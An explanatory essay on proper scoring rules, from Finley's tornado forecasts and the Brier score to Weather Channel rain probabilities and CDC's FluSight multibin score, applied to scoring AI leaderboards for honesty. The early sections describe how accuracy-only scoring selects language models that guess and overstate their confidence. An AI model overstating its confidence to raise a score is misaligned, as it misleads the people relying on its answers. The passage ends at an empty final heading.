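# What forecasting tournaments teach about scoring AI leaderboards for honesty

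## How a scoring rule rewards or punishes honesty

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Developers use it to see how their models compare, customers to choose a model, and researchers and journalists to roughly track progress. Many of these models are large language models, which answer in ordinary text. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, the share of questions they get right, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" usually both score zero.

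Brier (1950), writing from the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, said that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The scale also affects the forecasts, because a forecaster who knows how the score works can submit whatever will score best, even if it differs from what they think.

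The same thing can happen with a language model that plans nothing, because its developer chooses which version to keep. Suppose two versions of a model each know 60 answers out of 100. On the other 40 questions, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10 right. The guesser scores 70 on accuracy and the other scores 60, so a developer who keeps the higher scorer also keeps a habit of guessing, even without intending to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues from a similar pair of models. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, and help determine which models are released to the public. The forecaster's role is therefore split between the developer,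 who responds to the scoring rule, and the model, which gives the answers.

Honesty here means only that the confidence a model reports matches the confidence it has. It leaves out other parts of truthfulness, such as avoiding misleading omissions and flattery. A model that is 90% confident in a false answer and reports 90% is honest but mistaken. One that is 55% confident but states its answer without qualification has overstated its confidence, even if the answer is right. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whom Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, described a similar fault when he called leaving uncertainty out of forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency".

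There is some evidence that a model has an internal confidence that its reported confidence could match. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites work in which a model's internal activations helped to predict whether its answers were right. But a leaderboard's operator normally has only the reports and the right answers, and so must rely on the scoring formula to encourage honest reports.

### Proper and improper rules

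A scoring rule is the formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It can also score a choice to answer or abstain. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents the idea as a game against Nature in which you quote a probability distribution, learn the outcome, and receive a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if quoting your true belief gives you the best expected score, whatever that belief is. It is strictly proper if every other quote gives you a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

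Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and must report some number q. An obvious rule charges the absolute error, the plain distance between the report and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The forecaster expects to lose

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

That expression keeps falling as q rises to 1, so the best report is 1. A belief of 0.51 would lead to the same report. Each small step towards 1 lowers the penalty by a fixed amount if it rains and raises it by the same amount if it stays dry. Because rain is more likely, every step lowers the expected penalty.

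The Brier score squares the distance. For N questions, with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ of 1 or 0, it is

(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better. The forecaster with a belief of 0.7 now expects to lose

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about tomorrow's weather and is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The other term is zero only when the forecaster reports q = 0.7. Because errors are squared, each further step towards 1 reduces the penalty on wet days by less and increases the penalty on dry days by more. The expected reduction and the expected increase are equal when the report matches the forecaster's belief.

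The logarithmic score is the other common choice. Written as a loss, it is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, so only the probability given to the actual outcome counts.

| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

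Under absolute error, a forecaster can expect a better score from falsely claiming certainty than from reporting honestly. Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score improper "despite its intuitive appeal". For yes-or-no events, this score is equivalent to absolute error, except that higher scores are better. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

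The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen, the loss is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. Raising the forecast to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier loss but doubles the logarithmic loss to 9.2.

The logarithmic and Brier scores can also disagree about who did better when there are more than two outcomes. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had put 50% on a win, 30% on a draw and 20% on a loss, while a rival had put 55% on a win and 45% on a draw. The rival gets the better logarithmic score because they gave the actual result more probability. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the outcomes, and the first forecaster does slightly better on it because they spread the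 remaining probability more evenly.

Neither rule penalizes small departures from honesty very much. Under the Brier score, as MacKay points out, a report that differs by 0.1 from the forecaster's honest estimate worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so someone with another reason to shade a forecast slightly can do so with little penalty.

Accuracy, treated as a scoring rule for probabilities, gives one point if the outcome rated most likely occurs. Gneiting and Raftery class this rule as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects 0.7 points whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 1. Accuracy therefore doesn't reward her for reporting her actual belief rather than any other probability above 0.5.

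### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they use. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but lacks resolution, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

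The Brier score takes account of both. MacKay sets out a standard way to split it, which, with lower scores better, reads

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. In the 30% climate it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is also the score of a forecaster who says 30% every day. A better forecaster might sort the days into two equal halves, one with a 10% chance of rain and one with 50%, and report those figures. Resolution is then 0.04, which improves the score to 0.17. If the same forecaster exaggerates the difference and reports 0% and 60%, resolution stays at 0.04, but a calibration error of 0.01 worsens the score to 0.18.

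Calibration doesn't prove honesty either. The better forecaster could know which days were risky, report 30% every day, and still pass any calibration check. An honest but overconfident forecaster would fail it.

Researchers can test how much a scoring rule changes a language model's reports. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns reward. They used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. One training run rewarded only right answers. In the other, the model also had to state its confidence, and the reward was one point for a right answer minus the Brier score of that confidence.

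Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% with the plain reward and 62.1% with the Brier term. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.37 with the plain reward and 0.03 with the Brier term. The plain-reward model got 37% of its answers wrong, so it would have a gap of 0.37 if it claimed certainty every time. Its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The Brier-trained model did clearly better at this, so resolution improved along with calibration.

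The model was already overconfident before this training, with a gap of 0.53, so the plain reward was not the only cause. On six other sets of questions, though, the plain reward widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the Brier term reduced it to 0.21. The direction of the effect probably carries over to leaderboards, but the size may not, because training directly on a score puts more pressure on a model than choosing between finished versions by their rank.

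A weather forecaster can't choose the event being scored, but a language model writes the answer whose correctness it then rates. Under the Brier score alone, it could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The combined reward, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, removes this incentive. With an honest confidence of p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and warn that it no longer holds if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An honest answer at 50% confidence would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

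### Hedging, exaggeration and extremizing

Hedging means reporting a safer forecast than one believes, usually one nearer the middle or the base rate, to protect a score or a reputation. Strategic exaggeration means reporting a more extreme probability than one believes in order to improve the chance of winning a contest.

Contests in which only rank counts can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule provides. In 2010, MacKay was leading a World Cup prediction contest at the University of York's mathematics department, which used the Brier score, a proper rule. With a few games to go, he submitted much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, because he wanted to finish first. He expects players just behind the leader to do the reverse for the same reason and stake everything on one result.

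A contest or leaderboard is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. A proper scoring rule helps but does not guarantee this. MacKay notes that if an employer pays a weather forecaster by Brier score, the bonus has to be proportional to the score. A bonus paid only when the score passes a threshold gives the forecaster a reason to gamble or to play safe.

Meteorologists and statisticians often use "hedging" more loosely, to mean reporting anything other than what one believes. Gneiting and Raftery, for example, apply it to a forecaster who reports a single value with complete certainty, which is the opposite of caution.

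Extremizing involves no misreporting, though it sounds like exaggeration. It is a statistical adjustment made by whoever combines several forecasts. For example, even if every contestant reported honestly, an organizer might average their estimates, get 0.7, and publish 0.8.

### Abstaining

Most benchmarks do not ask for probabilities at all. They ask for an answer, and the model's only way to express doubt is abstention, saying that it does not know. A scoring rule still applies. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and minus L for a wrong answer. A model whose confidence in its best answer is p expects

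p − (1 − p) × L

from giving it. That beats the zero for abstaining when p is greater than (1 − p) × L, and rearranging gives the answering threshold:

t = L / (1 + L).

The result goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) show in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that such a system should abstain when its expected loss from answering is larger than the loss from rejecting. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, then abstaining under the points above has a loss of 1/(1 + L). The expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is below 1/(1 + L), which is the same threshold.

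Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 version lists 3.) An operator can get the same behavior without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold, t, for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues do in their 2026 experiments. Either way, whoever is answering has to know the penalty or the credit for abstaining to apply the threshold.

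Accuracy is the case L = 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a model guessed the birthdays of 365 people it knew nothing about, it would get about one right and 364 wrong on average, and would rank above a model that always abstained. With a penalty of 1, it would lose 363 points on average. Nearly all the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed reward this kind of guessing.

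With a single penalty, a model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below a threshold. At L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so models that are 76% and 99% confident both answer, and models that are 74% and 2% confident both abstain. Asking the same question under several penalties narrows the range. If a model acts on its confidence, answering at L = 3 and abstaining at L = 9 means that its confidence is between 75% and 90%.

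Averaging over every threshold t from 0 to 1 leads back to the Brier score. The points can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Compared with perfect decisions, a model then loses 1 − t when it abstains on an answer that would have been right, and t when it gives a wrong one. For a model that acts on a confidence of q, the average of these losses over all thresholds is (1 − q)²/2 if its answer is right and q²/2 if it is wrong, which is half the Brier score.

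Gneiting and Raftery present a general theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that essentially every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted collection of such threshold decisions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. A rule is strictly proper only if every range of thresholds, however short, carries some weight. A leaderboard with one fixed penalty puts all its weight on one threshold, so under L = 3 a model could treat every answer it is more than 75% confident in as a certainty without lowering its score.

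## Rain and tornado forecasts in the United States

Weather forecasters ran into the trouble with accuracy in 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado-forecasting experiment. Finley worked from weather maps drawn each morning and afternoon. From March to May he stated, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern states, whether conditions were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He counted a "favorable" forecast as right if a tornado appeared in the district in that time, and an "unfavorable" one as right if none did. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

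| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

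The difference comes from the 100 tornado forecasts. Changing them all to "no tornado" would have made 28 right forecasts wrong and 72 wrong ones right. Forecasting a tornado improves expected accuracy only when a tornado is more likely than not, and Finley did so when the chance was nearer a quarter. These forecasts were still the useful part of his work, since a tornado followed 28% of them and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. Scoring by accuracy encourages a model to answer too often on a question-and-answer benchmark, but it would have encouraged Finley to forecast too few tornadoes, because he got credit each time he forecast none and none occurred.

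Within six months of Finley's paper, three critics had proposed other measures. Gilbert took the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, and calculated the share in which both happened, which is 28/123, or 0.23. He then subtracted the number of hits expected from random forecasts, about 1.8, from both 28 and 123, which lowers the score to 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle's measure gives 0.14. Gilbert's and Peirce's measures both give zero to a forecaster who never forecasts a tornado, which fixes the problem Gilbert had found.

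They don't remove the incentive to fit forecasts to the score, though. Under Peirce's measure, if the number of tornadoes is taken as given, each extra tornado forecast adds 1/51 if a tornado follows and subtracts 1/2,752 if none does. It therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above 51/2,803, or 1.8%. Under accuracy, the chance must be above 50%. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% should therefore forecast a tornado under Peirce's measure and no tornado under accuracy, and nobody learns of the 10% estimate in either case.

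The right threshold depends on who is using the forecast. Nichols, another participant in the dispute, argued in 1890 that a small probability could justify a tornado warning but not an ordinary forecast, because missing a tornado does so much more harm. He also thought forecasts would be worth more if they conveyed how likely the event was. With that information, a farmer and a railroad can each apply their own threshold.

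Murphy observes that nobody in the dispute seems to have asked whether a score might affect a forecaster's decision to forecast a tornado. Scoring by accuracy gave Finley an incentive not to forecast tornadoes, but he apparently ignored it, since his 100 tornado forecasts lowered his accuracy.

### Brier's argument

In 1950 Brier wrote that a forecaster often had to choose between ignoring the verification system and letting it "do the forecasting for him". He called the second "hedging" or "playing the system", and recognized that it was tempting because working out how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than working out the weather. He argued that a satisfactory scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He doubted that such a scheme was possible for most forecasts, but he thought it was possible for probability forecasts, and proposed what is now called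 the Brier score.

Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. He added up the squared errors for both rain and no rain, which doubles the scores, so the figures below are half of his to match the version used here. The forecaster scored about 0.10. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and someone who relied on a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.22. So a forecaster gets a little credit for predicting that the period will be wetter than usual, and much more for telling the wet occasions from the dry ones.

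Brier expected forecasters to learn from the score. He wrote that anyone who tried to beat it by reporting only 0 and 1 would soon find that "he is fooling nobody but himself". A section of the Weather Bureau had been using the score for several months on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods. The score drew some criticism at first, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to forecasters' disappointment that they could seldom forecast rain with much confidence.

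That disappointment suggests that forecasters learned something about their own ability from the score, but it's weak evidence that they became more honest. Brier reports no forecasts by the same people under a different score. He also tabulated 85 experimental forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. They may have believed every number they wrote down and needed results like these to learn that their beliefs were too extreme.

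### What forecasters meant by a chance of rain

Meteorologists worked out the theory in the 1960s. Murphy and Edward Epstein discussed hedging, in the wider sense of the word, in 1967. In 1968, Winkler and Murphy proposed two standards for a good assessor of probabilities. The normative standard is whether the probabilities are consistent with each other and with the assessor's own judgment. The substantive standard is how much the assessor knows about the weather.

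The National Weather Service began adding a probability of precipitation to its public forecasts across the country in 1965, despite some resistance from forecasters and the public. Officially, the number was the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a point, averaged over the points in the forecast area. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) describe a questionnaire they gave to almost 700 of the service's forecasters. The respondents preferred different definitions of both "precipitation" and its probability, and often used unofficial ones in their forecasts.

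This makes honesty hard to judge from scores. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of rain somewhere in the city and a 30% chance at the official rain gauge. If she thinks the question is about the city, she honestly reports 50%. The service then checks her forecast against the gauge, and over many such days she seems to exaggerate.

An experiment by Murphy and Winkler in St. Louis shows how easily forecasters mixed up the definitions. Between November 1972 and March 1973, 14 forecasters gave several probabilities for the same periods, including the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at a gauge is also rain in the area, so the probability for the area should never be lower than the probability for any gauge. It was lower in 59 of 770 cases. In another 685, the forecasters made it equal to the highest of the five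 gauge probabilities, which would be correct only if any rain in the area were certain to reach that gauge.

The forecasters did much better with two other quantities, the average chance of rain at a point and the fraction of the area they expected to get wet. These are mathematically equal, and the forecasters gave the same number for both in 93% of cases. They therefore seem to have misunderstood the area probability in particular, rather than just being careless with numbers. They would not have learned this from a scoring rule, which only gives them a reason to report their belief about the event they think the question describes.

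Despite these confusions, official forecasters did well when researchers checked their probabilities against the weather. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed operational and experimental programs in the United States in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated. In a sample of National Weather Service rain forecasts from the same study, the Brier score was about 31% better than the score from always forecasting the average frequency of rain.

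Things other than the Brier score could explain this good calibration just as well. Forecasters made the same kind of forecast every day and soon saw whether it had rained. They could also consult computer-generated probabilities, and one of the 1970s experiments examined how much that guidance affected them. Good calibration is evidence against a widespread habit of exaggerating or playing safe, but it doesn't show whether the score prevented that habit or forecasters would have been honest anyway.

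### The Weather Channel's missing 50%

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded the private broadcaster's online forecasts every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They compared 169,163 forecasts, made up to nine days ahead for 42 American cities, with hourly rain records from nearby weather stations.

The company's low probabilities of rain were much too high. It gave a 20% chance of rain in 4,930 same-day forecasts, and it rained after only 5.5% of them. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23% and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, when the average stated chance was 26% and it rained 18% of the time.

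The other oddity was that the company seldom said 50%. The counts for a few lead times show where this happened:

| Days ahead | Forecasts of 40% | Forecasts of 50% | Forecasts of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same day) | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| 3 | 1,486 | 231 | 720 |
| 8 | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |
| All lead times, 0 to 9 | 12,690 | 3,397 | 11,535 |

In its eight-day forecasts, the company gave a 60% chance of rain over 40 times as often as a 50% chance. Nobody can know enough about the weather that far ahead to justify such a pattern. The nine-day forecasts also had a cluster at 60%, but for each probability stated nine days ahead, it rained only between 12% and 32% of the time. The eight- and nine-day forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of the average frequency of rain would have had.

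Commercial incentives could explain both patterns. People who get soaked after a dry forecast blame the forecaster, while people who carried an umbrella for nothing soon forget about it, so a company that depends on its audience has a reason to hedge by overstating small chances of rain to protect its reputation. The same company might avoid 50% because it sounds like a refusal to forecast.

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the company, describe a more mundane process behind the numbers. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly. Software then adjusted the other figures as little as possible to match. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the software apparently treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. The gap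 at 50% was widest in forecasts more than six days ahead, where human forecasters rarely intervened and the figures came almost straight from the computer models.

The study contains no evidence about viewers' complaints or instructions from management, so we can't tell from it whether the company also liked the results. The counts weaken the claim that the company avoided 50% to please its customers. The same-day forecast would be the natural place to do that, but 50% was more common there than either 40% or 60%. The overstated low chances are harder to explain. They appeared where people had edited the forecasts, which is consistent with both a clumsy tool and a preference for overstating the chance of rain.

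Whatever the reason for the overstated forecasts, the Brier score would have done little to discourage them, because it penalizes small departures from the true frequency only lightly. Reporting 20% when the true frequency is 5.5% worsens the score on those forecasts by 0.145², or 0.021. Correcting all of them would have improved the company's overall same-day score from 0.095 to about 0.089.

### Comparing dry places with changeable ones

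A weather service also wants to know which of its offices forecasts best, but raw scores are a poor guide because they depend on the local weather. H. H. Clayton, one of the later participants in the argument over Finley, complained in 1891 that the percentage of successful forecasts goes up whenever the weather is settled. The Brier score has the same weakness. In a dry city where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who says 5% every morning scores 0.05. In a city where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning scores 0.25. A good forecaster there might get that down to 0.15, which is still three times worse than the score of the dry city's forecaster, who says the same thing every day.

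Services dealt with this by using skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple reference forecast such as the local average:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (reference's Brier score).

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines the skill score as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a proportion of the gain that a perfect forecast would achieve. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The forecaster in the dry city now gets 0 and the one in the changeable city gets 0.4.

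Brier scores and skill scores can also rank real forecasts differently. For the Weather Channel's forecasts six days ahead, Bickel and Kim report a slightly better Brier score in the warm half of the year (0.156) than in the cool half (0.159). But rain was also easier to forecast in the warm season. Always forecasting the average frequency of rain would have scored 0.163 then and 0.170 in the cool season. The cool-season forecasts had the better skill score, 6.1% compared with 4.1% for the warm season.

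A skill score depends on the choice of reference. Clayton wanted to use the historical frequency of rain at a place. The frequency during the period being scored is a convenient alternative, but no forecaster could have known it beforehand. In Brier's ten-forecast example, the forecaster's skill is 57% against the historical frequency of 20% and 55% against the 30% that actually occurred. Murphy sides with Clayton because using the frequency from the scored period gives forecasters no credit for recognizing that the period will be unusual.

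Pooling forecasts from different places can also make a forecaster appear skilled when they aren't. Hamill and Juras (2006) include the Brier skill score among the measures that can misstate skill. For example, suppose it rains on 10% of days in one city and 50% in another, and a forecaster always gives each city's average. The forecaster's combined Brier score is 0.17. If the service uses the pooled average of 30% as its reference, which scores 0.21, the forecaster appears to have a skill of 19%, even though the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another in either city.

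A skill score does not make forecasters comparable when they issue different sets of forecasts. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service, the Weather Channel and CustomWeather. The National Weather Service forecast up to three days ahead, the Weather Channel up to nine and CustomWeather up to 14. Averaging all of each provider's forecasts would penalize those that forecast further ahead, so a fair comparison has to match forecasts by lead time.

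### How a skill score can reward a false report

Skill scores have a more serious defect. Murphy showed in 1973 that they can be improper even when they are built from the Brier score, because the reference forecast's score, which they divide by, also depends on the weather.

Suppose the local average chance of rain is 20%, and a forecaster believes tomorrow's chance is 50%. The service calculates a separate skill score for each day, dividing the forecaster's squared error by the squared error of the local average. That average's squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, if tomorrow is dry, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it rains. The same squared error by the forecaster therefore counts 16 times as much on a dry day as on a wet one, so the forecaster can expect a better score by forecasting a chance of rain well below 50%.

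An honest report of 50% gets a skill of 1 − 0.25/0.04 = −5.25 if it stays dry and 1 − 0.25/0.64 = 0.61 if it rains. The average is −2.32. A report of 6% gets 0.91 if it stays dry and −0.38 if it rains, for an average of 0.26. In general, with a belief of p and a reference of c, the report with the best expected skill is

q = p c² / (p c² + (1 − p)(1 − c)²).

This equals p only if the reference is 50% or the forecaster is already certain.

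The distortion shrinks if the service adds up the forecaster's squared errors over a whole period, adds up the reference's squared errors, and divides once at the end. One day's weather then has little effect on the divisor. For a forecaster who believes 50% on every day, with the reference still at 20% and each day's weather independent of the others, the figures are:

| Days in the total | Best report | Expected skill, honest report | Expected skill, best report |
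|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | −2.32 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 49.6% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

After ten days, a forecaster can gain only about 0.01 by shading the forecast, and after a hundred days, almost nothing. Averaging a hundred separate daily skill scores would not remove the incentive to shade, because each day would keep its own lopsided divisor and the best report would still be 6%.

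For rare events, even a large number of forecasts may not remove the incentive to misreport. If Finley had given probabilities and his reference had been the overall tornado frequency of 1.8%, the 51 tornadoes would have accounted for 98% of the divisor and the 2,752 quiet cases for the rest. One more tornado would have changed the divisor by a tolerable 2% or so. In a single district with one or two tornadoes a season, one more could double the divisor or increase it by half, and the incentive to misreport would return. A service can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor before anybody forecasts. For example, where it rains on 20% of days, it could use 0.16, the long-run Brier score of the reference. The skill score is then just the Brier score on another scale, so it stays proper.

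Murphy's result shows which forecasts would earn a better score, but not whether any forecaster acted on that incentive. Most of the American evidence has the same limit. Showing that a scoring rule changed forecasts would require comparing the same forecasters under two rules, or similar forecasters under different rules, and none of these cases includes such a comparison. The closest evidence is Brier's complaint about forecasters playing the system, which came from inside the Weather Bureau but had no figures to support it. The Weather Channel's numbers were plainly distorted, but the documented causes are its software and its computer models.

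Some researchers have thought that properness matters less once the forecasts have been made. The psychologist J. Frank Yates held that a rule need not be proper to be useful for assessing how well a collection of forecasts matched events. That is reasonable if the forecasters never knew about the score and nothing depends on the result. It is less reassuring if the score is used to choose between forecasting systems, including the machine-learned weather models that researchers now rank. Suppose two programs forecast rain for a set of days, half of which turn out rainy, and the reference forecast is 20%. One program always forecasts 50% and the other always forecasts 6%. The second has a much higher average daily skill score, even though neither program is responding to the scoring rule. A ratio on an AI leaderboard can go wrong in a similar way if the model's own answers change the divisor.

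## The influenza contest that adopted an improper score

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting contest called FluSight almost every winter since 2013–14. Many of the teams' forecasts are public, so anyone can alter them and score them again. Researchers could therefore measure how much a team would have gained by misreporting its forecast, which nobody did for the early weather forecasts.

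Teams from universities, companies and government agencies send in forecasts every week of the flu season. Eleven teams entered 14 models in 2015–16. For the contest's first several years, teams forecast influenza-like illness, the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms. The seven targets were the share one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the share at the peak.

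For each target, a team spread probabilities totaling 100% across a set of bins. The timing targets had one bin per week. The targets for the share of visits had bins a tenth of a percentage point wide up to 13%, plus one bin for anything higher, so a forecast of next week's share consisted of 131 probabilities.

The CDC judged the first season's entries qualitatively and introduced the logarithmic score in 2014–15, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. FluSight used the logarithm without a minus sign, so higher scores are better and zero is perfect. To compare teams, the CDC averaged their scores over weeks, targets and places. Undoing the logarithm turns the average back into a probability. For example, a team that always put 50% on the right bin would average −0.69, which converts to 0.5.

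### Credit for near misses

With bins this narrow, a very good forecast can get a poor score. Suppose a team spreads its probability evenly over 11 bins, from half a point below the eventual share to half a point above it. That forecast would serve a hospital planner very well, but it puts only 9% of the probability on the correct bin, so it scores −2.40. CDC also revises its illness figures after publication, and a small revision can move the outcome into the next bin.

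CDC modified the score before the 2015–16 season to allow for this. Its *Forecast Evaluation* page defines the modified score as the logarithm of the total probability a team gave to the bin containing the outcome and the bins just before and after it. In CDC's example, a team gives the season a 20% chance of starting in week 44, 30% in week 45 and 10% in week 46. The season starts in week 45, so the team scores ln(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = ln(0.6) = −0.51. The ordinary logarithmic score would have been ln(0.3) = −1.20.

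McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, used one neighboring bin on each side for every target. In later seasons CDC widened this to five on each side for the illness targets and kept one for the timing targets. The general formula is

multibin score = ln(p₋d + … + p₀ + … + p₊d),

where p₀ is the probability on the bin with the outcome and d is the number of neighbors counted on each side. With d = 5, the planner's favorite forecast gets the full 100% and a perfect score of 0.

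### How a false report scores better

The score is improper because the windows overlap. Suppose a forecaster is sure the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely. Probability placed on week 4 earns credit in all three cases, but probability placed on week 3 earns none if the peak comes in week 5, which is too far away. She therefore gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain of week 4. That false report always scores 0, while an honest one has an expected score of −0.27.

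This example comes from Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, which expands a letter Bracher published that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In another of the note's examples, the forecaster thinks week 4 is the likeliest peak but gives some chance to every week from 2 to 6:

| Peak week | True belief | Credit if she reports it | Best report | Credit for the best report |
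|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the forecaster reports her true beliefs, her expected score is −0.64. The report with the best expected score, −0.46, assigns zero probability to a peak in week 4, the week she considers most likely.

Bracher explains the pattern by showing that counting the neighbors is the same as blurring the forecast (replacing each bin's probability with the average over its window), applying the ordinary logarithmic score, and adding a constant. The ordinary score is proper, so the forecaster does best when the *blurred* forecast matches her belief. She therefore has a reason to submit a sharper forecast that blurring will turn into her belief. In the table, averaging the best report over each three-week window gives exactly the true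 beliefs.

Sometimes no report, once blurred by the score, matches the forecaster's true belief, and the best available report can be even stranger. A forecaster who gives week 2 a 60% chance, with smaller chances for weeks 3 to 6, gets the best expected score by putting about 91% on week 3 and the rest on week 5. Bracher calls all of this hedging, in the broad sense meteorologists use, though the reports are more concentrated than the forecaster's beliefs.

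CDC could have allowed for near misses without this side effect by using fewer, wider bins that didn't overlap, since the logarithmic score stays proper on bins of any width. But then a forecast of 2.9% could miss an outcome of 3.1% because a boundary lay between them, which is what counting neighboring bins was meant to prevent.

### What the false reports would have gained

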